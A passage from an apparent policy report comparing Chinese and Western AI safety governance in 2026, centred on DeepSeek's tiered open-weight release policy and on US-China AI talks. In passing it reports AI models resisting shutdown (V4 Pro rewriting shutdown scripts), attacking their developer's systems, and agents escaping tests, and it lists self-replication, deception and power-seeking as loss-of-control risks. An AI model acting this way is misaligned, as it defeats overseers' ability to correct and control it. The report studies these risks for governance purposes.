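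DeepSeek's reason, quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), is that a growing body of research suggests the most capable general-purpose models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that others have called the policy China's first on frontier risk written specifically for open weights. The framework by Zhipu and Concordia AI staff is a few weeks older, but DeepSeek's describes the company's own release decisions.

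#### Four risks and three questions

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as large-scale deception), and loss of control. DeepSeek uses "loss of control" more narrowly than most Chinese officials do, and treats weapons knowledge as a separate risk. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) lists DeepSeek's examples of loss of control, including AI systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves, deceive, seek power or resist changes to their goals.

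For each risk, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The answer to the third question depends on how people get the model. DeepSeek therefore reviews its web and API services separately from the release of weights, and approval for one does not count as approval for the other. If it plans to publish a model's weights, it tests the model with the service's guardrails off.

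These tests are a major improvement because they examine something closer to what a downloader would have. But a model that passes them could still fail against a determined attacker, who would also retrain it. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, then measured the result. DeepSeek could add the same step, though it would take more computing power.

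#### Three levels

DeepSeek assigns each model one of three levels for each of the four risks. It compares the model with the strongest open-weight models, which people can download, and with the leading models that companies offer only through a controlled service.

| Level | How the model compares | What DeepSeek must do before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Follow the standard safety assessment |
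| L2 | Equal to or above it, but below the leading closed models | Analyze how close the model is to the red lines, apply safeguards, test without guardrails, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Show that a safety margin remains between the model's risk and the red lines, keep a written record and get the committee's approval |

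DeepSeek takes the categories for its red lines, or intolerable risks, from version 2.0 of the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, according to ChinaTechNews. For L2 models, it prefers safeguards that still work after release. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists the company's options as pausing the release, switching to another version of the model or removing dangerous abilities.

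Rating each risk separately is sensible because a model can be mediocre overall but very good at hacking, which an average score would hide.

According to the fullest account, 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek will filter its training data, use further training to make the model safer, and watch for public reports of problems after a release. With every general-purpose model, it will publish a model card confirming that it carried out the assessment, summarizing the results and giving its reasons for the release. This would put DeepSeek among the few Chinese developers that regularly publish results at launch.

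DeepSeek also says its license and terms of use cover the harms it has identified, though a criminal would ignore those terms. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the MIT License, which doesn't restrict harmful use.

#### The ethics committee

An ethics committee oversees the policy. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when needed.

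China's 2023 rules on ethics review already require a committee like DeepSeek's at organizations that do ethically sensitive research, including on AI. The rules call for at least seven members, including people from outside the organization. Published descriptions of DeepSeek's committee mention outsiders only as occasional guests.

The committee includes the model and product teams, so people who want a release get to vote on it. DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases, which should help protect the test results from pressure. But nobody outside the company can overrule the committee or currently check its reasoning on an L3 model. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses.

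### One model at different levels

Suppose DeepSeek had finished a hypothetical model in mid-July 2026, with this policy already in use. The model reaches step 14 on average in the 32-step network attack that the British and American institutes used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.2, then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed. DeepSeek would use more than one test, but on this one the model would be at L2 for cyberattacks. Suppose it is at L1 for the other three risks.

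DeepSeek could offer the model through its API fairly soon, with filters and account bans. Publishing the weights would take longer. Evaluators would test the model without guardrails, and analysts would work out how close it was to a red line, for example whether it could attack a well-defended network without help. The company might remove some hacking material from the training data or give the weights to security firms first. The committee would then approve or refuse the release.

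Suppose DeepSeek waits until Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3, which reaches step 17. The strongest downloadable model would then be better at hacking than DeepSeek's, so the level of DeepSeek's model would fall to L1 even though the model hadn't changed. The last two rows below extend the example with invented scores.

| Situation | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed models | DeepSeek's model | Level |
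|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before K3's weights are public | 11 | 28.5 | 14 | L2 |
| After K3's weights are public | 17 | 28.5 | 14 | L1 |
| After more training | 17 | 28.5 | 29 | L3 |
| After closed models improve to step 31 | 17 | 31 | 29 | L2 |

In the last row, a model that could nearly complete the attack gets an easier review because American companies have released stronger ones.

### Is a moving threshold reasonable?

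The argument for it is that a release should be judged by how much danger it adds. If criminals can already download a better hacking model, withholding a weaker one protects few people and deprives researchers of a useful tool. A comparison is also easier than an absolute judgment, because evaluators can run the same tests on two models, while nobody knows exactly which score means that a model could help a terrorist.

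But a weaker second model can still add danger if it is cheaper to run, easier to jailbreak or better at one task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, was only middling at hacking but very cheap to run.

A bigger problem is that the threshold can rise indefinitely. Each developer can publish a model slightly weaker than the best one available, while the least careful company keeps raising the limit for the rest. Since nobody can recall published weights, the open-weight reference can't easily come down. DeepSeek's evaluators must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which could reveal this problem, but it is unclear how much weight the committee would give the cumulative contribution.

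DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only at L2 and L3, even though the red lines are supposed to be the fixed part of the system. If another company published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could rate a slightly weaker model of its own L1 and release it through the standard procedure, even if that model also crossed the line. DeepSeek's general promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk would still apply, so the standard assessment might prevent the release. Requiring a red-line analysis at all three levels would be safer.

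Under the policy, Concordia AI's results would put V4 Pro's capabilities at L1 throughout, even though the model tends to rewrite shutdown scripts.

Reports differ on what DeepSeek compares when it assigns a model to L1. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes L1 models as less capable than the strongest open-weight model, while 程 describes them as lower risk. If DeepSeek compares risk, poor safeguards or a tendency to resist shutdown could move a model up a level. If it compares only capability, the propensity tests don't affect the level, and a weak model that behaves badly gets no extra scrutiny. DeepSeek should clarify which it compares.

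The moving threshold can also become stricter in practice. If Moonshot and MiniMax keep removing cyber abilities from their public models, the open-weight reference will rise more slowly, and more of DeepSeek's models will need a full review. The policy therefore tends to amplify the effect of other companies' release decisions.

The L2 range may also shrink. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) interprets UK AISI's cyber results as showing that open-weight models are catching up with the best closed ones. If the two reference groups converge, a small improvement could take a model from L1 almost straight to L3, and the rule on safety margins would matter much more.

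*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a tiered approach to open weights, but it would let developers open any model only after giving credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. DeepSeek asks for that kind of evidence mainly when a model matches or beats those already available. The stricter rule would delay many harmless releases, but it wouldn't weaken each time a competitor released a dangerous model.

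### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds

The three American laboratories mostly define their thresholds by the harm a model could help cause.

| Company | Example of a threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon | Stronger protection against misuse and theft of the weights |
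| OpenAI | The model could automate complete cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Safeguards before release, and during development at the highest level |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm | Tighter security for the weights and limits on misuse |
| DeepSeek | The model matches the strongest open-weight or closed models | Extra review before DeepSeek publishes the weights |

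A threshold based on harm does not change when a competitor releases a more dangerous model, but its weakness is vague wording, as with Google DeepMind's "severe" harm. Outsiders could in principle check DeepSeek's ratings more easily, provided DeepSeek names the tests and reference models it used.

OpenAI and Anthropic also take competitors into account. OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Since a revision in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. But both treat competitors as a reason to reconsider a safeguard, while DeepSeek uses them to decide which safeguards apply in the first place.

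American laboratories also focus more on what happens before a release. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. DeepSeek says its policy covers a model's whole life, but the three levels only affect releases, so they would come too late if the company lost control of a model during training.

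### Why companies are doing this now

Some of it may be sincere. DeepSeek paid for an assessment that it could not veto, and the results were unflattering. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, recently said that self-improving AI would require international cooperation to keep the world safe. MiniMax had a more immediate reason for concern, because its model had attacked its systems.

Expected regulation probably explains more of the timing, because officials had already promised AI legislation. DeepSeek's three levels also resemble the tiered rules that Cheung and Wang think Beijing may introduce. A company that already has its own system will find official rules easier to follow and may influence how regulators write them.

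The government is also better placed to regulate than in 2023, when it put growth first. China's leaders gained confidence from DeepSeek's success in early 2025 and promised new AI laws (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Developers have good reason to think officials will now accept somewhat slower releases.

The influence of European law is easiest to see in DeepSeek's wording. Its list of risks is nearly identical to the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, except that it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. The code also calls for developers to keep a safety margin. The EU's AI Act applies to models offered in Europe wherever the companies behind them are based, so DeepSeek has a practical reason to use the same terms, though it could also have taken them from Concordia AI. DeepSeek's policy wouldn't relieve its European customers of their own duties,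 and ChinaTechNews notes that they may still need to test downloaded weights themselves.

Reputation abroad matters to companies that want foreign users. American politicians increasingly treat Chinese models as they once treated Huawei's network equipment. According to Lawfare, the annual defense bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. A safety policy may reassure a European bank or an Indonesian start-up, but it will do little to reassure people who mainly worry about espionage or Chinese government influence.

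Money is the motive hardest to separate from safety. Open release has helped companies with too few chips to serve everyone. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A company with enough chips, however, earns more by keeping its best model closed and charging for access. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, can do this more easily than Moonshot.

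Liu Wei, a researcher quoted by Ma, thinks the new limits balance innovation and security while leaving open source intact. That may be right for most models. For the strongest ones, DeepSeek's policy would allow it to sell access through an API while withholding the weights, which could be both the safest and the most profitable choice. Delaying the paid service as well would be much stronger evidence that safety is DeepSeek's motive.

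## How Chinese and Western priorities compare at the end of 2026

The West changed at least as much as China did in 2026, and in more than one direction, although people who compare the two often treat the West as a fixed standard. In September President Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax," according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). That year, California and the European Union gained binding powers over frontier developers.

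### What Western governments can now require

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI. An executive order from June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Officials went further on June 12, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare calls this a de facto licensing system.

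That seems stronger than anything Beijing has publicly done to a frontier developer. But it depends on officials' discretion, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to pass. The CAC's chatbot filings have a similar weakness. Members of Congress have made three major proposals for a federal regulator, but Transformer reported in December that none had become law.

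Some US states have clearer rules. Under California's SB 53, in force since January, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The main limitation is that developers choose their own thresholds, so a company could comply by publishing and following a weak framework.

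The European Union has the broadest formal powers. The Next Web reported that since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption protects the tests from which the companies' agents escaped. The law also covers Chinese models offered in Europe, so the Commission could test DeepSeek's models for these risks before China requires such testing.

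Britain's AI Security Institute can't compel developers to do anything. Its influence comes from its test results, and it doesn't need a company's permission to test a model that anyone can download.

Outside reviewers have also found serious weaknesses in Western laboratories' own safety work. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Anthropic had one of the highest grades in the AI Safety Index, so even the leading Western laboratories set a fairly low standard on loss of control. But METR could write the review only because Anthropic had published its reasoning. The closest Chinese equivalent is Concordia AI's assessment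 of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### The three risks, government by government

| Government | What it seems to put first | What it can compel | What it has enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Political security and fast adoption of AI | The CAC can keep a public AI service offline | Content rules; no public case on the three risks |
| United States (federal) | Staying ahead of China | Export controls; no licensing law | Withdrawal of two Anthropic models |
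| California | Disclosure by the largest developers | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in |
| European Union | Four kinds of systemic risk | Evaluations, limits on sales, and fines | Formal investigations planned |
| Britain | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Nothing | Nothing |

Chinese and Western priorities are most alike on cyberattacks. Officials in both Washington and Beijing worry about criminals using capable models and about the other country's hackers. This makes it easy to agree on the risk, but cooperation is hard because the tests that would reassure the other side could also reveal how good a country's own tools are.

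Western developers and evaluators do more than their Chinese counterparts to test what models will reveal about biological weapons, and both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice cover the risk. China relies more on its law on laboratories and materials.

China's top leaders arguably pay more attention to loss of control than their American counterparts. Xi Jinping now mentions it in public speeches, while the American president denounces efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy," as Channing Lee reports in SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). But California and the EU have binding rules that cover loss of control, and China has none.

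Some observers expect China to cope better in an emergency. Beijing's response to a rogue AI "could be simple," according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026): cut the power, black out the internet and arrest the people responsible. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The Guardian that centralized authority over infrastructure may leave China better placed than the United States. This is plausible for a model running in a Chinese data center, but much less so for an open-weight model with copies in dozens of countries, which the police in Beijing can't reach. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned that neither government appears ready for a real loss of control.

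### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The official talks between the two countries began in November 2023, when Xi met President Joe Biden in Woodside, California. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about creating a "red phone" for AI emergencies, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

The first dialogue, in Geneva on May 14, 2024, went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Four people who attended said the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls the same exchange "in-depth, professional, and constructive," but this is standard diplomatic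 language and little evidence of what happened.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow, but it was clear which decision it covered. The second round of the US-China AI dialogue never took place after Trump returned to office in 2025.

#### The Beijing summit

AI talks returned to the US-China agenda in spring 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. A week before Trump's visit to Beijing, China's foreign ministry said only that it had no information about the talks, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. During the visit, from May 13 to 15, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI.

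Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was a protocol to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models." That aim suits both governments, because neither has to limit its own military or intelligence services. But it is hard to reconcile with China's support for open weights, because a criminal group can download an open Chinese model as easily as a university can. A serious protocol would therefore have to address what developers publish. Bessent also wanted to put "U.S. values" into best practices and spread them worldwide, which Beijing was unlikely to accept.

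Chips remained a problem, as they had been in Geneva. Around the time of the summit, Washington reportedly approved sales of up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips to each of about ten Chinese companies. The American rules require the chips to pass through the United States for testing and a share of the revenue to go to the US government. Researchers at Fudan University report that these conditions increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. They call the chip issue the most easily verified test of whether both sides are sincere about the AI dialogue.

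Some people have suggested trading "chips for safety," with Washington relaxing its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Such a deal would be hard to enforce because the United States can't take back chips after delivery and has few ways to check whether a Chinese company is keeping a promise about its internal tests.

#### September and November

By late summer there were still few details. Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing for ChinaTalk, warned that past talks had turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or failed because of unrelated disputes. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a deputy director at Tsinghua's security studies center, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue. Xiao argued for practical cooperation alongside competition.

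During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," while China called it the AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. The American name therefore doesn't mean the talks are specifically about machines smarter than people.

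The incident channel could be the more useful of the two. Without one, if an American company's AI agents broke out of a test and got into a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack by the US government. But the channel only helps if someone uses it promptly, and the brief announcements don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails." Bessent said both leaders thought humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions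 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans "involved" in military AI is broader than the Lima statement but much weaker. According to Voice of America, it appeared in no written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean an officer who studies each target or one who approves a long list in a few seconds. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

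### Why Beijing rejected a slowdown, and Trump did too

On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on frontier developers worldwide to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI made similar calls that weekend. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that without a slowdown, large groups of AI agents might gain control of the internet within a year, possibly within six months. He said a global slowdown would require China's cooperation.

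In the same essay, Amodei asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centers (quoted in Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible."

Beijing responded mostly to this second part. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance. He called AI important for the well-being of all humanity and wanted "open and inclusive development," according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times more bluntly called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to hold back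 Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

These objections make sense from Beijing's point of view. A freeze hurts the country that is behind more than the leader, especially if the leader keeps its chips and the follower can't buy them. Su said China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and won't put it at risk after years of catching up. Some analysts already consider the export controls a slowdown that the United States has imposed on China alone.

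But the objections are to the terms of a slowdown and who proposed it, not to Amodei's claim about dangerous agents, and Beijing didn't really deny the danger. On the same day as Guo's remarks, TC260 published Framework 3.0, which includes its own warning about AI that improves itself. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told The Guardian that there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

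Trump also rejected a slowdown. He said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins." Before meeting Xi, he wrote that AI would be a big topic "but I want to leave it exactly where it is," and that this was China's position too. Washington had never offered Beijing a slowdown, and no formal proposal exists that would apply equally to both countries. Beijing's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to one.

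This matters because many Americans reason that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, put this argument to a dozen experts. Matt Sheehan agreed that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off if both slowed down but neither wants to go first. He was more doubtful that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and said nuclear security specialists find that idea hard to accept. If he is right, losing a few months would harm either country less than its leaders fear.

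Others have proposed smaller steps. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests starting by agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns and by exchanging research. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese leaders came to believe for themselves that climate change was a problem, and that AI safety likewise has to become a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. Amodei's essay probably made safety look more like a foreign demand by tying it so closely to keeping China behind.

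### Do China's documents mean the gap is closing?

Optimists argue that the gap is closing because Chinese documents now name the same risks as Western ones, and such documents tend to foreshadow rules and company conduct. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is among the more hopeful readings, and treats Chinese statements as signs of willingness to coordinate. MIRI, an American nonprofit, wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, so it has a strong reason to look for such signs.

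#### Are these the same risks?

On paper, Chinese and Western priorities are largely the same. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control all appear in Chinese policy documents, though biological weapons get the least attention. It is harder to tell how much these risks matter to the officials in charge.

Lee argues that Americans debate how to balance safety against speed, while China mainly debates how to balance control against speed. In this view, the state's immediate worry is that AI will weaken the Communist Party's hold on information, data and social order. Lee's best evidence is a September essay by the security minister, Chen Yixin, who warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could trigger unrest. Chen called for stronger Party leadership and tighter control of data and online information, but not for slower development. Lee also asks whose control Xi means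 when he calls for "human control."

Alex Colville, writing for China Media Project (2025), makes a similar argument for doubting convergence. Colville and Lee are right about the order of priorities. Lee works for a Washington think tank that promotes American competitiveness, but the point about Chen is based on Chen's own words.

A regulator who wants AI agents to obey the Party and an engineer who fears a rogue AI could both support strict permissions and a working shutdown button. The difference in their motives matters much more for testing, because a regulator worried about unrest will check how a chatbot answers questions about Taiwan before checking what information it can provide about pathogens.

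Chinese leaders may also interpret the same evidence differently. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans see every incident as a sign that artificial general intelligence is approaching, whereas China's political leadership had not drawn that conclusion. It sees AI first as a tool for improving many industries. If so, more incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face could change the leadership's views, but perhaps more slowly than Western researchers expect.

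#### Do the documents lead to rules?

Sheehan and Scott Singer make the best argument for this step, based on the first framework, parts of which became standards within a year. An expert told China Media Project in 2024 that leaders had stopped treating AI mainly as a matter of public opinion that they could leave to the CAC, and had begun to treat it as an issue of national power.

After the first framework, China moved quickly only on rules for labeling AI-generated content, which the CAC already knew how to regulate. More than two years after that framework, no Chinese rule in force requires developers to test models for any of the three risks. The mandatory standard for agents may be the first to come close to requiring such tests. The CAC's Wang Zhiwei has conceded that specialist testing is lacking.

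Lee attributes the delay to a division between agencies. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC mostly favor control, while the planning commission and the industry ministry push for speed. The government's target for the use of agents and smart devices rises to 90 percent by 2030. Scientists and officials who focus on frontier risk seem to have much less authority than either group. Lee acknowledges that the division isn't neat, because the CAC also supervises the committee that writes the framework. Ideas about loss of control can therefore reach a powerful agency.

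Sheehan has been more cautious than some people who cite him. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still linked to technological progress and competition with other countries.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consulting firm Eurasia Group gives another reason for the change in tone. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's July speech, she argues that Chinese officials saw the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while China's models lagged. Now that the models are near the frontier, she argues, Beijing has to engage with other countries' concerns if it wants to lead. This would explain why official attention to safety increased before regulation did, since a speech is enough to reassure a foreign audience. Lu notes that China still places only modest requirements on foundation models, and she leaves open whether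 action will follow.

#### Do they change what companies do?

The evidence is mixed. DeepSeek's new policy covers nearly the same risks as the documents, but most Chinese companies worry more immediately about breaking rules on political content, which can threaten their business. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, expecting American companies to solve the hard problems of alignment and security and planning to build on that work.

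Relying on American safety methods could save Chinese companies a lot of effort if American laboratories publish them. But the laboratories keep some methods private, and a method that works on one company's model may need a lot of adjustment for another's. Relying on them also becomes a worse plan as Chinese models catch up, because a new problem might appear in a Chinese model first.

Some companies are also moving toward self-improving AI, which TC260 warns about. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea," according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). In jacquesthibs's view, Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. The post also notes that some readers may take the alarming *Qiushi* essay as the journal's own opinion, and that the essay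 doesn't call for slowing down.

Even if the documents reliably led to rules and conduct, the gap might not close, because its size also depends on what happens in the West. The White House has made it easier for Beijing to compare well on attention to loss of control. But California and the EU moved ahead on binding rules in the same year that China published another voluntary framework.

### What Chinese readers make of Western warnings

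Western writing on extreme AI risk has a larger Chinese audience than many of its authors probably realize. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by a GovAI fellow, collects 61 Chinese media sources on four American essays about superintelligence.

| Essay | Chinese articles | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
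| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *AI 2027* | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | More than 20 | Over 1 million |

Amodei also wrote the last of these, in which he describes the Communist Party as a serious threat. A popular technology account on WeChat nevertheless summarized the essay faithfully and called him "gentle and elegant." On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, discussions of it got nearly 280,000 views. One user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.

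Of the 61 sources, 85 percent were neutral, taking no position on the essay's claims. The study calls this serious and sympathetic engagement. That fairly describes their tone, but a neutral summary doesn't show that its writer or readers agreed. The sample includes only people who chose to write about these essays, so it can't show how common such worries are in China.

Much of the coverage left out politics. Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. Among sources on Amodei's essay, 18 percent mentioned it. One financial outlet translated almost the whole essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat, and another translator changed "CCP" to "large state entities." The study attributes the omissions and changes mostly to choices by writers and editors, since the originals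 are freely available in China.

These omissions affected how readers saw the September dispute. Someone who had read only an abridged version of Amodei's January essay would know him as a man worried about technology. The Global Times editorial then presented him as an opponent of China's rise. Both descriptions are partly true, but few Chinese readers would have seen them together.

The study's mild picture should also be read with censorship in mind. In *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, Wang (2026) argues that public debate about AI in China is quiet because it is controlled, not because people consent. People can read that AI might escape human control, but they are less free to organize against a company or a government plan. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they are satisfied, and Chinese officials face much less open pressure over AI than American officials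 do.

A small group of readers may have the most influence on policy. Sheehan describes how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates and bring ideas from them into regulation. The GovAI study concludes that future talks can skip the basics, at least with participants who know the technology, but the diplomats China sent to Geneva were mainly interested in chips.
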